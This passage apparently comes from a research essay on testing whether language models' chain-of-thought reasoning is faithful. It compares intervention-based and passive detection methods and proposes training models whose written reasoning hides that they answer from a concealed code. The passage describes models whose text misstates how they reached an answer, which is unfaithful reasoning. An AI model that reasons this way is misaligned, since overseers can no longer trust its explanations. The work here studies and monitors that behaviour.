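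This intervention is closer to the definition of faithfulness than $\Delta p$ is, because it starts from what the text states. A changed answer is good evidence as long as the training removed only the intended information. If the training damaged the model more widely, the answer could change for unrelated reasons, so researchers have to check that the copy still answers other questions as before.

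An unchanged answer is much weaker evidence. Tutek and colleagues point out that it doesn't prove the chain of thought unfaithful. A model might know that 7 × 8 = 56 both from memory and by adding seven eights. If it used memory and said so, and training then erased the memory, it could still get 56 by adding. The test would count the step as irrelevant even though the original explanation was true. Training may also fail to erase the information completely. The first problem also affects $\Delta p$, since another part of the network may take over when the shared features are gone.

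NeuroFaith, a method that Bhan and colleagues introduced in 2025, identifies the key concepts in a model's explanation and checks inside the model whether they influence the prediction. Suppose someone asks for the capital of the country where Mozart was born, and the model explains that Mozart was born in Austria, so the answer is Vienna. If suppressing the internal representation of Austria lowers the probability of Vienna from 0.9 to 0.2, that supports the explanation. If the probability stays at 0.9, the model may have linked Mozart to Vienna without using Austria.

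The method depends on finding the right representation of Austria. If the researcher suppresses the wrong direction in the activations, the answer won't change even if the explanation is faithful. Testing only the concepts in the text also can't reveal a hint that the text leaves out.

Interventions on the text take fewer resources. Researchers can truncate the chain of thought, replace it with meaningless filler, insert a mistake or paraphrase it, and measure how the answer's probability changes. On Llama and the logic puzzles, Wang and colleagues got average scores of about 0.65 for truncation and filler and 0.40 for inserted mistakes. Paraphrasing made almost no difference, which is consistent with the model using the meaning rather than the exact words.

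These interventions don't agree closely. $\Delta p$ had a rank correlation of about 0.10 with the text interventions and 0.25 with unlearning. Judging by its confidence interval, the unlearning score covered only about 100 questions, so the true correlation with unlearning could be anywhere from roughly 0.05 to 0.43. Wang and colleagues expected low correlations because each method tests something different. That is reasonable, but correlations would also be low if some of the methods didn't work, and nobody can distinguish these explanations without cases whose faithfulness is already known.

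### The case for measuring without intervening

Passive measures have two advantages over interventions. First, they leave the model's computation unchanged. An intervention can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, and its behaviour in that state may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Second, passive measures can detect an association even when a backup route would hide the effect of an intervention.

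The best evidence for passive measures comes from decoding answers. Cox and colleagues could usually predict a model's final answer before it wrote any reasoning, and Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* tracks the predicted answer through the text. Suppose a classifier predicts option B from the activations with 95% confidence at token 50 and every later token, while the model writes 400 tokens weighing A against C before it settles on B. The text then presents the choice as undecided after the model had apparently made it. A developer could detect this mismatch without an intervention, while the model is running.

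This works because the classifier predicts B, and one can compare that prediction with what the text says about B. Distance correlation makes no such prediction, so it can't show that the activations and the text disagree about anything in particular.

Decoding also has limits. A classifier might predict B from features of the question that make B likely, before the model has settled on an answer. The model could also favour B early and use the remaining text to check it, so the deliberation would be real even though it never changed the answer. To separate these cases, researchers would have to change the early activations or the later text and see whether the answer changes.

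Another approach compares the structure of the computation with the structure of the text. Wang and colleagues describe a detector in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) that builds two graphs for each response. One graph traces which internal components contributed to each sentence, and the other is built from the sentences' activations. The detector calculates the fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance between the graphs, and a large distance suggests unfaithful reasoning.

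This detector is the existing method closest in idea to the proposed test. Gromov–Wasserstein distance and distance correlation both compare the distances within one set of points with the distances within another, but Gromov–Wasserstein distance uses the best match between the points, whereas distance correlation uses a given pairing. The detector treats the sentences of one response as the points, so it can score the chain of thought that a user is reading. But it isn't purely passive. Wang and colleagues class it as a causal method because it uses circuit tracing, and it needs supervised training.

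The detector's score had a rank correlation of 0.30 with $\Delta p$, the highest of any method in Wang and colleagues' comparison. A high detector score indicates less faithful reasoning and a high $\Delta p$ indicates more faithful reasoning, so the correlation should be negative if the two measures agree. Unless Wang and colleagues reversed the detector's score first, +0.30 means that the two measures tended to disagree.

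### A design that would validate the test

Wang and colleagues note that no gold standard for faithfulness exists. Researchers could get around this by training models whose reasoning they know.

The researchers add a code to each of the two-step arithmetic problems described earlier, in which a model works out 2 × 9 − 19 modulo 97 by first reducing it to 18 − 19. The code also determines the answer. They fine-tune 40 copies of one base model. Twenty learn to answer from the calculation, and twenty learn to answer from the code while still writing out the calculation. In ordinary prompts the code and the calculation agree, so both groups write the same text and give the same answer, but the text is faithful only in the first group.

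The researchers then have to confirm that the training worked. In a separate set of prompts, they make the code and the calculation disagree, and in another they change the written 18 to another number. The faithful models should follow the calculation and the changed number, and the unfaithful ones should follow the code. If a model fails either check, the researchers leave it out of the comparison.

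For the main test, all the models read the same 2,000 questions with the same written reasoning. The table of text embeddings is then identical for every model, so any difference in distance correlation must come from the activations. Common causes, such as topic, are also the same for every model and can't separate the groups by themselves. The researchers fix the layer, token position and encoder beforehand, use the bias-corrected estimate, and predict that the faithful models will score higher.

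Distance correlation gives one value per model, so the sample size for this comparison is 40, not 2,000. If the test were worthless, its AUC for telling the groups apart would be 0.5 with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{20+20+1}{12 \times 20 \times 20}} \approx 0.092.$$

An AUC above about 0.68 would be significant at the 5% level. With only five models in each group, it would have to exceed about 0.87.

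The same models allow a comparison with two other methods:

- **A linear probe** learns to predict from the activations whether the model is using the calculation or the code. The researchers train it on all but one pair of models and test it on the pair left out. This relies on the fine-tuned copies staying similar enough for a probe to transfer between them.
- **An intervention** removes the internal representation of the intermediate result, 18 in the example, and measures how far the answer's probability falls. It should do well, because the researchers used similar interventions to confirm which models were faithful. It is better seen as an estimate of what is achievable than as a fair competitor.

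Distance correlation could easily fail here, because both groups probably represent the 18 and differ only in whether the answer uses it. If the probe separated the groups and distance correlation didn't, there would be little reason to prefer distance correlation, since a probe takes about as much compute.

If it succeeded, the researchers should make the task harder. They could train models that use the code on 25%, 50% or 75% of questions and see whether the value falls steadily as the share rises. They could also add models that consistently name the wrong method, and models that truthfully describe one fixed rule. The theory predicts that distance correlation will get both wrong, but a probe might not.

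The last step is to try the test on ordinary models with every setting unchanged, because a model that researchers have taught to be unfaithful may represent its real reasons differently from one that became unfaithful in ordinary training. The researchers would add hints to the questions and use only answers that changed with the hint. For each model, they would calculate one value for questions where its text acknowledged the hint and another for questions where it didn't, matching the two sets for topic, length and the option the hint favoured.
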